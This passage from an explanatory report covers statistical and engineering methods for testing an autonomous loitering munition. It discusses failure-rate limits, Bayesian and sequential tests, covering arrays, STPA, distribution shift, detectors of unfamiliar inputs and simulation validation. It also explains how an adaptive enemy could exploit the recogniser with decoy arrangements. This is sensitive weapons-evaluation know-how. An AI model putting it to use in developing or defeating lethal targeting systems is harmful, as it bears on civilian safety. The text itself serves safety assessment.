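Someone also has to score each trial correctly, which can be difficult. Salako and Muhammad found that when a log records that a classifier failed but not how, the data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even if an assessor tries to use them cautiously. For the munition, a log that lists only "failed sorties" would not distinguish missed tanks from struck ambulances. Salako and Muhammad also describe the difficulty of judging an intervention. If a car's monitor brakes, analysts have to use a model to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise.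 They would have to do the same whenever a safety officer aborts the munition's dive a second before impact.

### The impossibility arguments

Civil aviation has long required fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli asked how long it would take to test software to a similar standard. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years.

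Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by considering an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and has watched it run without failure for a time t₀. For that observer, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 30 clean sorties with the munition, such an observer should give about even odds that the next 30 will also be clean, and only about a 9% chance that the next 300 will include no wrongful strike.

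Large fleets require such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that one failure per billion hours still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An army that launches 10,000 munitions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrongful strike, should expect about ten wrongful strikes. To expect only one, it needs a rate of 1 in 10,000, and nearly 30,000 trials with no such strike to demonstrate that rate.

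The best-known version of the argument is about cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same zero-failure formula to the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. They found that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this.

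That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. The precision of an estimate depends on the number of failures observed, so a system that fails less often needs more testing to measure its failure rate. By the same calculation, estimating a wrongful-strike rate of about 1 in 1,000 to within 20% would take about 96,000 sorties. Less severe events require much less testing. Kalra and Paddock's figure for reported crashes is only 1.6 million failure-free miles, about a month's driving for their fleet.

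These arguments apply to weapons only in part. A wrongful-strike rate of 1 in 1,000 per sortie is a far weaker requirement than one failure in a billion hours, and a wealthy programme could test for it. At ten sorties a day, the 2,995 sorties required would take about ten months. But the result would cover only one software version and one mix of conditions, and the developer might have issued 40 weekly updates by then. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophistication that protects a force from its enemy also makes faults more likely. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that other writers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They had argued that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. Faster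 computers had already moved it by making very long simulated tests affordable, though it is then uncertain whether the simulation and its scoring are right.

### Adding evidence from before the trials

All the figures so far assume that testers know nothing about the munition before the trials. In practice they have design documents, component tests and experience with similar weapons, and Bayesian statistics lets them use this knowledge. An assessor begins with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the trial results. Classical 95% confidence means that a weapon worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, whereas Bayesian 95% confidence means a 95% probability that the weapon is better than the limit, given the prior and the trial results.

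With few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and few people can honestly state a probability for every possible failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. The assessor states a probability θ that the system already meets an engineering goal ε, and a floor below which no real system's failure rate could fall. The method then takes, of all the priors that fit those statements, the one that gives the least favourable answer. When there have been no failures in n trials, the confidence that the rate is below p is at least

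θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose the army wants 95% confidence that the munition's wrongful-strike rate is below 1 in 1,000. Its engineers were aiming for 1 in 10,000, and the rate is assumed to be no lower than 1 in 100,000. The number of test sorties needed then depends on how sure the assessor was before testing that the engineers had met their target.

| Prior confidence that the rate is 1 in 10,000 or better | Sorties needed with no wrongful strike | Sorties needed with one |
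|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 | about 7,620 |
| 80% | 1,731 | about 6,220 |
| 90% | 830 | about 5,400 |

A strong prior of 90% cuts the number of clean trials needed from 2,995 to 830, but a prior of 50% doesn't reduce it at all. A single wrongful strike removes the reduction even for an assessor who began at 90%. The least favourable prior in that case is one in which good munitions are extremely good, because a wrongful strike is then strong evidence of a bad one. An assessor who tried to be careful by assuming that a good munition only just met the goal would require about 3,400 sorties instead of 5,400. This is an example of how naive attempts at caution can produce overconfidence, as Zhao and colleagues warn.

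Zhao and colleagues suggest that a prior of 90% could come from simulation, the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, and simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. For example, the munition could have a small, separate program that stops it from attacking outside the search area. Verifying that program would support a strong prior that the munition won't attack outside the area, but not that it won't attack ambulances inside it, because recognising an ambulance depends on the learned component, which nobody can verify in this way.

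A company's record with earlier munitions is limited evidence about a new one. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a method that has succeeded in all n of its past uses has an expected chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again. Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which would be enough here. But each success counts only if that munition had a wrongful-strike rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower. Showing this for one munition by trials alone would have taken nearly 30,000 sorties without a wrongful strike. The new munition must also be similar to the old ones, and there is no agreed way to measure similarity between programs.

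Papers that apply these methods to cars differ on how much they reduce testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that they could reduce the required mileage to a feasible level if confidence is already fairly high, though each software version would still need some time on the road. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that Bayesian statistics alone do not justify less real-world driving, partly because a small change to the software can make earlier evidence unrepresentative. The two positions are compatible because any reduction in testing comes from the prior evidence, and the formula only keeps people from claiming more than that evidence supports.

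A related proposal limits the possible damage while confidence is still low. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues in which an operator puts a few vehicles into service, uses their safe operation to justify a cautious prediction for a short period ahead, and then expands the fleet. An army could likewise begin with a few munitions in places without civilian traffic. But it would learn nothing in those places about strikes on civilian vehicles, and in other places it would need a reliable way to find out what each munition had hit.

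### Stopping early and fixing faults along the way

In a sequential test, testers don't have to fix the number of trials in advance. They update a running score after every sortie and stop when it reaches a threshold for acceptance or rejection. Suppose they want to distinguish a good munition, with a wrongful-strike rate of 1 in 10,000, from an unacceptable one, with a rate of 1 in 1,000, and will tolerate about a 5% chance of error either way. They would accept the munition after about 3,270 sorties without a wrongful strike, and reject it if it made a second wrongful strike within roughly the first 1,800.

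The test therefore saves sorties mostly when the weapon is bad. A munition with a true rate of 1 wrongful strike per 100 sorties would make its second after 200 sorties on average, which would usually end the test. A good munition still has to fly thousands of sorties.

This works only if testers set the stopping rule beforehand. Suppose a programme must show 30 clean sorties in a row, and after each failure it makes a "fix" that changes nothing and starts counting again. A munition with a true wrongful-strike rate of 5% would pass after about 73 sorties on average, and it would be certain to pass given enough sorties. The official record might then include only the last 30. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* notes that statisticians dispute how far Bayesian methods reduce the problem of stopping when the results look good. Leaving out the earlier failures,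 however, is misleading under any method.

A reliability growth curve is meant to account for how software improves as faults are fixed. Analysts plot the time between failures as engineers find and remove faults, fit a curve, and use it to estimate how reliable the latest version is. The Department of Defense guidebook includes "autonomy performance growth curves" among its methods. Growth curves are good planning tools because a flattened curve is a sign that more of the same testing will not get a programme to its target.

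Testing is much better at finding faults than at proving that a system is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, its estimated mean time to failure rose by a factor of about 3.7, while total testing time rose by a factor of nearly 12. Common faults tend to appear and be fixed first, so the remaining faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli projected how much testing one experimental program would need to meet aviation reliability standards. They found that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear.

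The munition's requirement is far looser, so a growth curve would not have to be extrapolated as far. The prediction would still depend on future fixes working as well as past ones and adding no new faults. Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted such curves to 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues argued that such predictions help with planning but should not be the direct basis for safety decisions.

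### Comparison with a human-operated weapon

Some people would say that a fixed number is the wrong target, and that a force should ask whether the autonomous munition does better than the crews it replaces. This gives the number a meaning, since commanders already accept some rate of error from people. It does not necessarily make the test shorter. Let h be the crews' wrongful-strike rate and a the munition's. To have an 80% chance of showing a real improvement with 95% confidence, Kalra and Paddock's method requires about

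n = a × (2.487 / (h − a))²

sorties. If crews make a wrongful strike on 1% of sorties and the munition on 0.5%, testers need about 1,240. If the munition's rate is 0.8%, they need about 12,400. For cars that cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, the same method gives 11 billion miles.

A force could settle for showing that the munition is not much worse than a crew. If both have a true error rate of 1% and the force would tolerate 1.5%, about 2,500 sorties should be enough. This may be a sensible compromise if the munition has other advantages, such as keeping its operators out of range, but someone has to justify accepting the extra half a percentage point.

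These figures also leave out uncertainty in the human rate. Even for American roads the rate is uncertain, because people fail to report many crashes and because driving keeps getting safer. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Crews in combat often never learn what they hit, so their recorded error rate is probably too low, which would make the munition look worse than it is. Testing crews over the same ground as the munition, with the same mix of vehicles, would remedy this but add many sorties. The comparison would also hold only for the decoys and tactics in the trial. Crews who have been fooled once may be harder to fool again, while the munition's software will make the same mistake until engineers change it.

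### Why an adaptive enemy defeats a fixed failure rate

A failure rate is an average over situations. If situation i occurs on a fraction wᵢ of sorties and the munition fails in it at a rate pᵢ, the overall rate is the sum of wᵢpᵢ over all situations. Every method described above estimates that sum and assumes the fractions will stay roughly the same in use as in testing. An adaptive enemy raises the fractions for situations in which the munition often fails.

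Suppose a certain arrangement of pipes and tarpaulin on a farm truck makes the munition attack it 90% of the time. By chance, something like it turns up on one sortie in 20,000. If the munition makes no other mistakes, its wrongful-strike rate is about 1 in 22,000 sorties, and even with properly run tests it has an 87% chance of flying 2,995 sorties without a wrongful strike. An enemy who wants to waste the munitions, or to provoke strikes on farmers, then discovers the arrangement and reproduces it on half of all sorties. The wrongful-strike rate rises to 45%, although neither the software nor its response to any given truck has changed.

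After the trials are over, the enemy chooses the situations the system will face. A larger sample would not solve this problem, and neither would a Bayesian prior built on peacetime experience or a correction for correlation. Littlewood and Strigini observed that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under a general stress that engineers can increase and measure. The enemy can therefore find a weakness in conditions that looked easy to the testers.

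Testers could instead try to show that the munition's failure rate stays below 1 in 1,000 under each tactic the enemy might use. That would take 2,995 sorties without a failure for each tactic, or 59,900 for 20 tactics, and the enemy might still use one that testers did not include. The Defense Science Board recommends continuous testing and continuous assessment of what adversaries can do. For the munition, this would mean that testers state which enemy tactics each failure rate covers and when they last checked it, and withdraw the rate once the enemy does something new.

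## Covering the range of operating situations

A failure rate holds only for the mix of situations in the trials, so testers have to choose those situations carefully. They first define the munition's operating envelope, then spread a limited number of trials across it. They also look for the situations in which the munition is most likely to fail, because the spread-out trials can easily miss them.

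### From a mission to an operating envelope

The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems tells planners to break a mission down into what the system must do, where, when, with whom and how. They then list the factors that could change the outcome and choose a few settings, or levels, for each. For the example munition, the list might look like this:

| Factor | Four levels inside the envelope | Outside the envelope |
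|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Open desert, scrub, farmland, low hills | Towns, forest |
| Weather | Clear, haze, light rain, blowing dust | Snow, heavy rain |
| Light | High sun, low sun, dusk, moonlit night | Moonless night |
| Target type | Tank, infantry fighting vehicle, troop carrier, self-propelled gun | Types missing from the training images |
| Target movement | Parked, slow, fast, in a column | Carried on a lorry or train |
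| Concealment | None, vegetation, netting, dug in | Under a roof |
| Decoys | None, inflatable, wooden, heated | Real wrecks used as decoys |
| Civilian traffic | None, single vehicles, farm machinery, busy road | Columns of refugees |
| Jamming | None, radio link, satellite navigation, both | False navigation signals |
| Friendly forces | None, over 5 km away, 1 to 5 km, under 1 km | Mixed in with the enemy |

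Choosing levels takes judgement. "Farmland" covers both a bare field in March and head-high maize in August, and if the munition behaves differently over the two, treating them as one level will hide the difference. But splitting every level in two would multiply the number of combinations by 1,024.

The right-hand column lists conditions in which nobody claims the munition works, so commanders need to see it before they use the munition in a new way. The guidebook gives two examples of changed missions: a surveillance aircraft that relies on satellite navigation but has to fly where the enemy jams it, and a ground vehicle built for American roads that is sent to Britain, where traffic keeps to the left. Testers should still fly some sorties just outside the envelope, because a munition can leave it mid-flight if the rain gets heavier or refugees come down the road.

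Ten factors with four levels each give 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testing each combination once, at ten sorties a day, would take about 287 years.

Coverage here means how much of the range of operating situations the tests examine. In software engineering, "code coverage" is the share of a program's code that runs during a test. That measure is little help in judging how well a learned recogniser has been tested, because the recogniser may run nearly all its code on a single photograph.

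### Designed experiments

Testers can save trials by starting from easy conditions and changing one factor at a time, but this misses the effects of interactions between factors. Suppose the munition stays inside its search area on 99% of sorties by day without jamming, 97% by day with satellite navigation jammed, and 98% at night without jamming. If the two reductions added up, the figure at night with jamming would be 96%. But without satellite navigation, the munition steers by comparing the ground with a stored map, and at night its camera can't image the ground well enough for this, so the true figure might be 60%.

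In a designed experiment, testers change several factors together according to a plan that lets analysts separate their effects. They choose the factors, the levels of each and a result to measure, such as how far the munition overshot its boundary. Analysts then estimate how much each factor matters and which ones interact. Planners usually run only a fraction of the possible combinations, so the results will not distinguish some effects from others. They can begin with a small experiment to identify the influential factors and use the remaining sorties to study those.

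Testers also randomise the order of the runs where they can. If they flew every desert sortie in the morning and every farmland sortie in the afternoon, they could not separate the effect of terrain from that of light. Testers cannot control the weather, however, so they usually group some runs in field experiments by condition, which reduces the information in each run.

### Covering every pair, and what that misses

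Combinatorial coverage has a more modest aim than estimating effects. It guarantees that every combination of a chosen size appears in at least one run. Mathematicians call such a plan a covering array. The US standards agency NIST gives an example with four inputs, each with two settings, in which five runs cover every pair of settings instead of the sixteen needed for every combination. Applied to the munition, it would look like this:

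| Run | Light | Jamming | Decoys | Civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Off | None | None |
| 2 | Day | On | Present | Present |
| 3 | Night | Off | Present | Present |
| 4 | Night | On | None | Present |
| 5 | Night | On | Present | None |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs, but the plan leaves out the hardest case, a night sortie with jamming, decoys and civilians all at once. It also omits an ordinary case, civilian vehicles with neither jamming nor decoys.

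The full list of ten factors contains 45 pairs of factors, each with 16 combinations of levels, for a total of 720 combinations. One run covers 45 of them, so 16 runs would be enough if no combination appeared twice. That is possible with up to five four-level factors but not with ten. Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues (2019), in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*, put the minimum for ten between 21 and 24 runs. A computer search by Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, had already produced a 24-run plan for twelve such factors, so planners who can carry out 24 runs could add two more factors without adding runs.

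Covering larger combinations takes many more runs. To cover every combination of levels from any three factors, the runs at each level of the first factor must cover every combination of levels from any two of the other nine. That takes at least 21 runs at each of the first factor's four levels, or 84 in total.

| What the plan covers, for ten factors at four levels | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Every pair of levels | Between 21 and 24 |
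| Every set of three | At least 84 |
| Every set of six | At least 4,096 |
| Every full combination | 1,048,576 |

A 24-run plan can cover at most 2,880 of the 7,680 possible sets of three levels, or 37.5%, so it will usually miss a fault that appears only when three particular levels coincide. Research on real software systems suggests that covering all pairs would expose about 70% of faults and covering all sets of three about 90%. Covering all sets of six was enough to find every fault in the systems examined. These percentages may not hold for a learned recogniser, whose errors may depend on details that no factor describes.

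Pairwise plans also work best for faults that appear every time. If the munition attacks the wrong vehicle on 10% of sorties under some combination of conditions, a single run of that combination will miss the fault nine times out of ten. A pairwise plan needs few runs to find software that crashes whenever two settings are combined, but a clean result is weak evidence that a failure is rare.

Some pairs are impossible, such as a vehicle that is both dug in and moving fast. Testers who delete a run containing such a pair also lose the other 44 pairs in it. They need a plan that excludes impossible pairs from the start, a variant that Kokkala and colleagues mention.

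### Searching for boundaries, outliers and failure paths

Covering arrays spread test runs across combinations of operating conditions before anyone knows which ones cause failures. Search methods use earlier results to choose the next run, which usually makes them better at finding failures. Because this concentrates runs where failures are more likely, the share of runs that fail is not an estimate of how often the munition will fail in service.

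Boundary testing looks for the conditions in which performance changes quickly. Testers need a simulation of the munition, a range of values for each factor and a score for each run. They first spread runs across the operating envelope, then add more wherever neighbouring results differ sharply. Suppose the munition detects 90% of tanks with the sun 20 degrees above the horizon, 85% at 15 degrees and 30% at 10 degrees. Testers would add the next runs between 10 and 15 degrees. The search produces a map of where the munition stops working, and testers can then check a few points on either side of that boundary at a physical test range. The Department of Defense guidebook lists several tools for this, including the Range Adversarial Planning Tool. They all depend on the simulation being accurate near the boundary, where it may well be least accurate.

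Automated outlier search picks out the few unusual runs in a large set of results so that engineers can investigate them. In 10,000 simulated sorties, the munition might stray from its planned route by 12 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 3 metres. A sortie that strayed by 40 metres would be more than nine standard deviations above the average, and an engineer should find out why. But the method finds only unusual behaviour, so it would miss attacks on ambulances if the munition attacked every ambulance it saw. Testers have to check separately for behaviour that is consistently wrong.

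Testers can generate cases for both searches with automatic domain randomisation, in which software produces thousands of varied scenes and varies the machine itself, for example by adding sensor noise or weakening a control surface. Someone still has to set realistic ranges for these variations. If the software never generates a tank with its turret facing backwards, neither search will show how the munition responds to one.

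Failure-path testing begins with a list of things that can go wrong inside the system, such as a lost connection, an impossible input, a full memory or two commands arriving together. Testers cause each fault and check whether the software detects it, records it and switches to a safe fallback. With the munition, they might cut the radio link during the search and again during the dive, feed it a position 500 kilometres away, or send an abort order at the instant it decides to attack. They record how to reproduce each failure and repeat the test after every software change. The list is never complete, and some failures don't appear until long after the fault that caused them.

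### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

An accident can also happen when every part works as designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, treats safety as a problem of control. Its inputs are a description of the system and a team of people who know it well. The Department of Defense guidebook describes four steps:

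1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. For the munition, one loss is the death of civilians, and one hazard is a dive towards a vehicle that is not a target.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives orders to whom and what information comes back. The operator sends orders to the munition's software, the software moves the control surfaces and arms the warhead, and video and position reports return to the operator.
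3. For each order, find the ways in which giving it or not giving it could be dangerous.
4. Work out what could cause each of these, including delays, wrong information and misunderstandings.

The third step uses four standard categories, shown here for the order to abort an attack:

| Category | Example for the abort order |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the order | A bus drives into view, but the operator's video has frozen |
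| Giving the order creates a hazard | The munition breaks off over a village and comes down there |
| The order comes too early, too late or in the wrong sequence | It arrives when the munition can no longer turn away |
| The order lasts too long or stops too soon | The abort signal ends and the munition resumes its attack |

The output is a set of design rules and tests. Based on the third row, engineers might require the munition to show the operator how many seconds remain before it can no longer turn away. Testers would then check whether the display is correct when the video arrives two seconds late. A covering array would not have included this test, because video delay was not among the ten factors.

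In a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, which the guidebook summarises, a team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but had not begun flight tests. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. For example, the protection meant to keep the aircraft within safe flight limits was inadequate, and the manoeuvre for returning control to a human might itself have been dangerous.

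That is a strong result for an analysis done before flight, but a single case without a comparison group can't show how many of the 50 issues another careful review would have found. An army can use STPA to decide what to test, but the results depend heavily on the team's skill and don't include an estimate of how often the munition will fail.

### Why a learned recogniser can fail inside a covered envelope

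A munition that passes tests covering every pair in the table could still fail under the same listed conditions, because the table describes scenes in human terms and the recogniser works from pixels. Two scenes can match on all ten factors but differ in the camera angle, the mud on the hull or the direction of the gun. If most training photographs showed tanks with their guns pointing forwards, the recogniser may have learned to rely on that shape. It could then miss a tank whose gun points backwards, even in weather and terrain where it had performed perfectly.

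Testers also can't use theory to predict how a machine-learning system will behave between test points, the way they can for a falling bomb. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the Department of Defense's developmental test office, warns that small changes in the input to a machine-learning system can produce chaotic changes in the output. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds that outputs depend in complex ways on the training data. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, most of which have no simple interpretation.

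Testers can reduce the problem by looking for factors they left out. They can group similar images of missed vehicles and look for what each group has in common. If most of the misses show guns pointing backwards, they can add gun direction to the table as an eleventh factor. They also need test images that are independent of the training images. Neighbouring frames from one flight are nearly identical, so a developer who trains on half of them and tests on the other half mostly measures how well the system memorised its training images. Keeping whole flights, and preferably whole locations, out of training gives a better test.

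### Measuring distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a learned system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. The scenery or the mix of vehicles may change. The meaning of an image can also change. For instance, if an enemy starts using captured vehicles, a vehicle's shape no longer identifies which side is using it.

For listed factors, the simplest measure compares their proportions in testing and in service. Suppose the test images were 70% desert, 20% scrub and 10% farmland, while images from service are 20%, 30% and 50%. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 50%, so testers would have to replace half of the test images to match the mix in service.

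Analysts can then estimate how the shift affects performance. If the recogniser misses 5% of tanks in desert, 10% in scrub and 30% on farmland, and tanks are distributed across these terrains in the same proportions as the images, it misses 8.5% of tanks in the test mix and 19% in the service mix. This estimate holds only if the miss rate within each kind of terrain stays the same, and a new crop or camouflage net could change it.

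Analysts can look for differences that nobody has listed by training a second program to tell test images from service images. They use equal numbers of each and check the program on images it has not seen. If it is right only about half the time, it has found no difference. Accuracy of 95% shows that the two sets clearly differ, but the difference may be harmless, since the program might have learned to spot a scratch on the new camera's lens. Missing a difference that matters is a worse error. For example, a small patch of paint could hide a tank from the system being tested while barely affecting the comparison.

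The best measure is the error rate on labelled images from service, because it shows directly whether the shift affects accuracy. But labelling the images requires establishing what each vehicle really was, which is often impossible in combat.

### How far to rely on detectors of unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector is meant to identify unfamiliar inputs while the system is running. Some detectors use the recogniser's confidence, and others measure how far an image lies from the training examples in the recogniser's internal representation. Engineers choose a threshold, and the detector flags any image beyond it. The munition could then call off the attack.

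Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If 1 image in 100 is unfamiliar, then out of 10,000 images it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. About 16% of its warnings will be right, and it will miss five unfamiliar images. Engineers can raise the threshold to reduce false warnings, but the detector will then miss more unfamiliar images.

Researchers often summarise a detector with a single score, the chance that it rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. A detector with a high score can still give an unacceptable number of false warnings at the threshold an army would use. The score also depends on which unfamiliar images the testers picked. Telling snow from desert is usually easy, but it is much harder to distinguish an armoured ambulance from a troop carrier it closely resembles, which is the case that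 matters most for wrongful strikes.

A fairer test is to remove one kind of vehicle from the training images, retrain the recogniser and the detector, and count how often the detector flags that vehicle. Testers can repeat this for each kind and report the worst result as well as the average. This still tests the detector only on kinds of vehicle they already have images of.

A recogniser can correctly identify an unfamiliar-looking tank and mistake an ordinary tractor for one. A flag from a detector of unfamiliar inputs is therefore a useful reason to break off an attack or ask the operator, but the absence of a flag is poor evidence that a target is genuine. If a flag always stops an attack, an enemy also has an incentive to make its tanks look strange.

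### Certifying tasks and conditions

Since evidence will be strong for some parts of the envelope and weak for others, a single pass or fail for the whole munition would waste much of it. Task-based certification gives separate permission for each task, under stated conditions. The Department of Defense guidebook compares it to the way people earn qualifications during training, and recommends withholding permission for tasks in which testers have not shown the system to be trustworthy. A certificate for the munition might include these entries:

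| Task and conditions | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack an armoured column in open desert, by day, with no civilian traffic | Permit | The munition met its limits in trials under these conditions |
| Attack the same column at night with satellite navigation jammed | Refuse | It stayed inside the search area on only 60% of sorties |
| Search farmland and report vehicles without attacking | Permit | A person checks each report, so a false one costs less |
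| Attack near a town | Refuse | Towns are outside the envelope |

This lets an army use a limited version early and add permissions as evidence arrives. It also requires testers to try the munition on whole tasks, which can expose failures that separate checks of its camera, navigation and warhead would miss.

Each permission to operate in a given set of conditions needs its own evidence. Six hundred trials divided among 20 sets of conditions leave only 30 for each, and 30 sorties without a wrongful strike are still compatible with a wrongful-strike rate of 9.5%. Testers can pool results from similar conditions only if they have a good reason to expect the system to behave similarly in them, and they often lack one when the system has learned components. Broader permissions would rest on more trials, but they may allow uses that the evidence doesn't support.

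Certificates also depend on someone being able to tell which conditions apply. An operator can check a map to see whether the search area includes a town, but may not know that civilian vehicles have entered the area since the last reconnaissance flight. Engineers should build limits into the software where they can, such as a map of forbidden areas, although the map is useless if jamming prevents the munition from determining its position reliably. For conditions that neither the operator nor the munition can check reliably, testers should assume the worst permitted case and certify the task only if the munition passed in that case.

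## Simulation and whether its results carry over to the field

Flying the example munition through every combination of the ten factors in its operating envelope would take about 287 years at ten sorties a day. Simulation could cover them all in under five days if each sortie lasts an hour and the army rents 1,000 computers that each run ten times faster than real time. Together they would complete 10,000 sorties an hour. Simulation also lets testers put ambulances and refugees in front of an armed munition without endangering anyone, and replay the same scene after each software update. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends using it extensively.

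A failure rate measured in simulation describes a model of the munition and its surroundings. Simulating ten million sorties instead of ten thousand makes the rate more precise but doesn't correct a mistake in the model. If the simulated vehicles are always clean, no number of runs will show what the munition does when mud covers the red cross on an ambulance.

### From pure simulation to live trials

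Engineers usually replace the simulated parts with real ones in stages, so that most faults appear while they are still cheap and harmless.

| Stage | What is real | What is simulated | A fault it might expose in the munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | The munition's software | Its computer, airframe, sensors and surroundings | The search pattern misses a strip along the boundary |
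| Hardware in the loop | The software and the onboard computer, sometimes the camera | Flight, scenery and targets | The computer responds too slowly to an abort order while tracking six vehicles |
| Surrogate platform | The software, another type of aircraft, the air and the ground | The munition's own airframe and warhead | Turbulence blurs the images and the recogniser loses its target |
| Mixed live-virtual trial | The munition in flight | Some of the targets, jamming or enemy units | The munition follows a column out of the search area |
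| Full live trial | The munition, vehicles and crews | As little as safety allows | Dust, heat and a decoy together cause a wrong attack |

A surrogate is especially useful for a loitering munition, which destroys itself when it attacks. Testers could put its software and camera in a reusable drone and fly hundreds of approaches. But a drone that dives gently won't show whether the software works in the munition's much steeper dive.

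Military testers call real people using real equipment "live", real people using simulated equipment "virtual", and simulated people using simulated equipment "constructive". One trial can combine all three, with a real munition over the desert, an operator at a simulated control station and fifty computer-generated enemy vehicles. GAO reported in December 2025 that the US Army's test command had run an event with live and virtual equipment at sites across the country. The command also uses digital models of its vehicle ranges to simulate weather that the real range may not have on the day of a test.

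In a mixed trial, the point where simulated data enter the system determines which parts are tested. Suppose testers fly the real munition over empty desert and want it to encounter an ambulance. Sending its software a message with the ambulance's position would bypass the recogniser and test only the decision rules. Inserting a computer-drawn ambulance into the camera's images would test the recogniser on drawings. Testing the lens, the recogniser and the decision rules together would require a real vehicle on the ground. A claim that the munition "avoided 50 ambulances" therefore means little unless testers specify which method they used.

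### How testers check a simulation

Verification checks that a simulation program correctly implements its designers' model, for example that a simulated munition loses height at the rate their equations give. Validation checks how closely the model matches reality for the purpose at hand. Accreditation is an official's decision that the simulation is good enough for a stated use. An official might accredit the simulation for estimating how far the munition overshoots its boundary, but not how often it makes wrongful strikes.

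Validation is the hardest of these. Before the test flights, testers should freeze the software version, use the simulation to predict the live results, and write down how large a difference between the two they will tolerate. After the flights, they should rerun the simulation with the measured wind, light and vehicle positions. This separates errors in the model from errors in the forecast conditions.

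Suppose the simulated munition detects 85% of camouflaged tanks, so testers expect 34 detections in 40 live runs, but they get only 26. If the simulation were right, a shortfall that large would occur in about one of every 700 sets of 40 runs, so the testers should conclude that the simulation is wrong about camouflage. Engineers can then correct the model, but they need new live runs to check the correction, because a model with enough adjustable settings can fit almost any past results.

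Small trials often make a poor simulation look good. If the simulated detection rate is 90% and the true rate is 70%, a test on ten live runs at the usual 5% significance level will detect the error only about 35% of the time. The rest of the time, testers could truthfully report "no significant difference" even though they had little evidence that the simulation matched the field.

Averages can also hide a simulation's errors. Suppose the simulated munition detects 95% of tanks in desert and 65% on farmland, while the real one detects 75% in desert and 85% on farmland. With equal numbers of runs in each, both averages are 80%. A commander who relied on the simulation would think the munition works better in desert, when it works better on farmland.

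Testers need to compare simulated and live results separately for each condition and publish a list of the conditions in which they agree. If every live run took place by day without jamming, the simulated results for jammed night sorties are extrapolations, no matter how many sorties were simulated.

### Rare failures and the missing live data

Validation is weakest for the failures that matter most. Suppose a simulation gives the munition a wrongful-strike rate of 1 in 10,000, and testers then fly 300 live sorties without a wrongful strike. This result agrees with the simulation, but a munition with a true rate of 1 in 200, fifty times higher, would also complete 300 clean sorties about 22% of the time. Testers would need about 30,000 live sorties to confirm the simulated rate directly, and being able to fly that many would make the simulation largely unnecessary.

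A technique called importance sampling reduces the computing needed to study rare events, but it doesn't solve this problem. Testers make a rare situation common in the simulation, then give each failure less weight to compensate. In N runs, the estimated failure rate is

(1/N) × Σ fᵢ w(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a failure and 0 otherwise, w(xᵢ) is the probability of that run's situation in service, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the simulation.

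For example, the munition meets the farm truck with pipes and a tarpaulin on one sortie in 20,000 and attacks it 90% of the time. Ordinary simulation would produce one such attack in about 22,000 runs on average. If testers put the truck in half of 1,000 runs, they will see about 450 attacks. They weight each attack by the truck's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, (1/20,000)/(1/2), or 1/10,000, and again estimate a rate of about 1 in 22,000. This estimate is correct if the testers thought to include the truck, know how often it really appears, and have a simulated munition that responds to it as the real one would. Only real images and live trials can establish how the real one responds.

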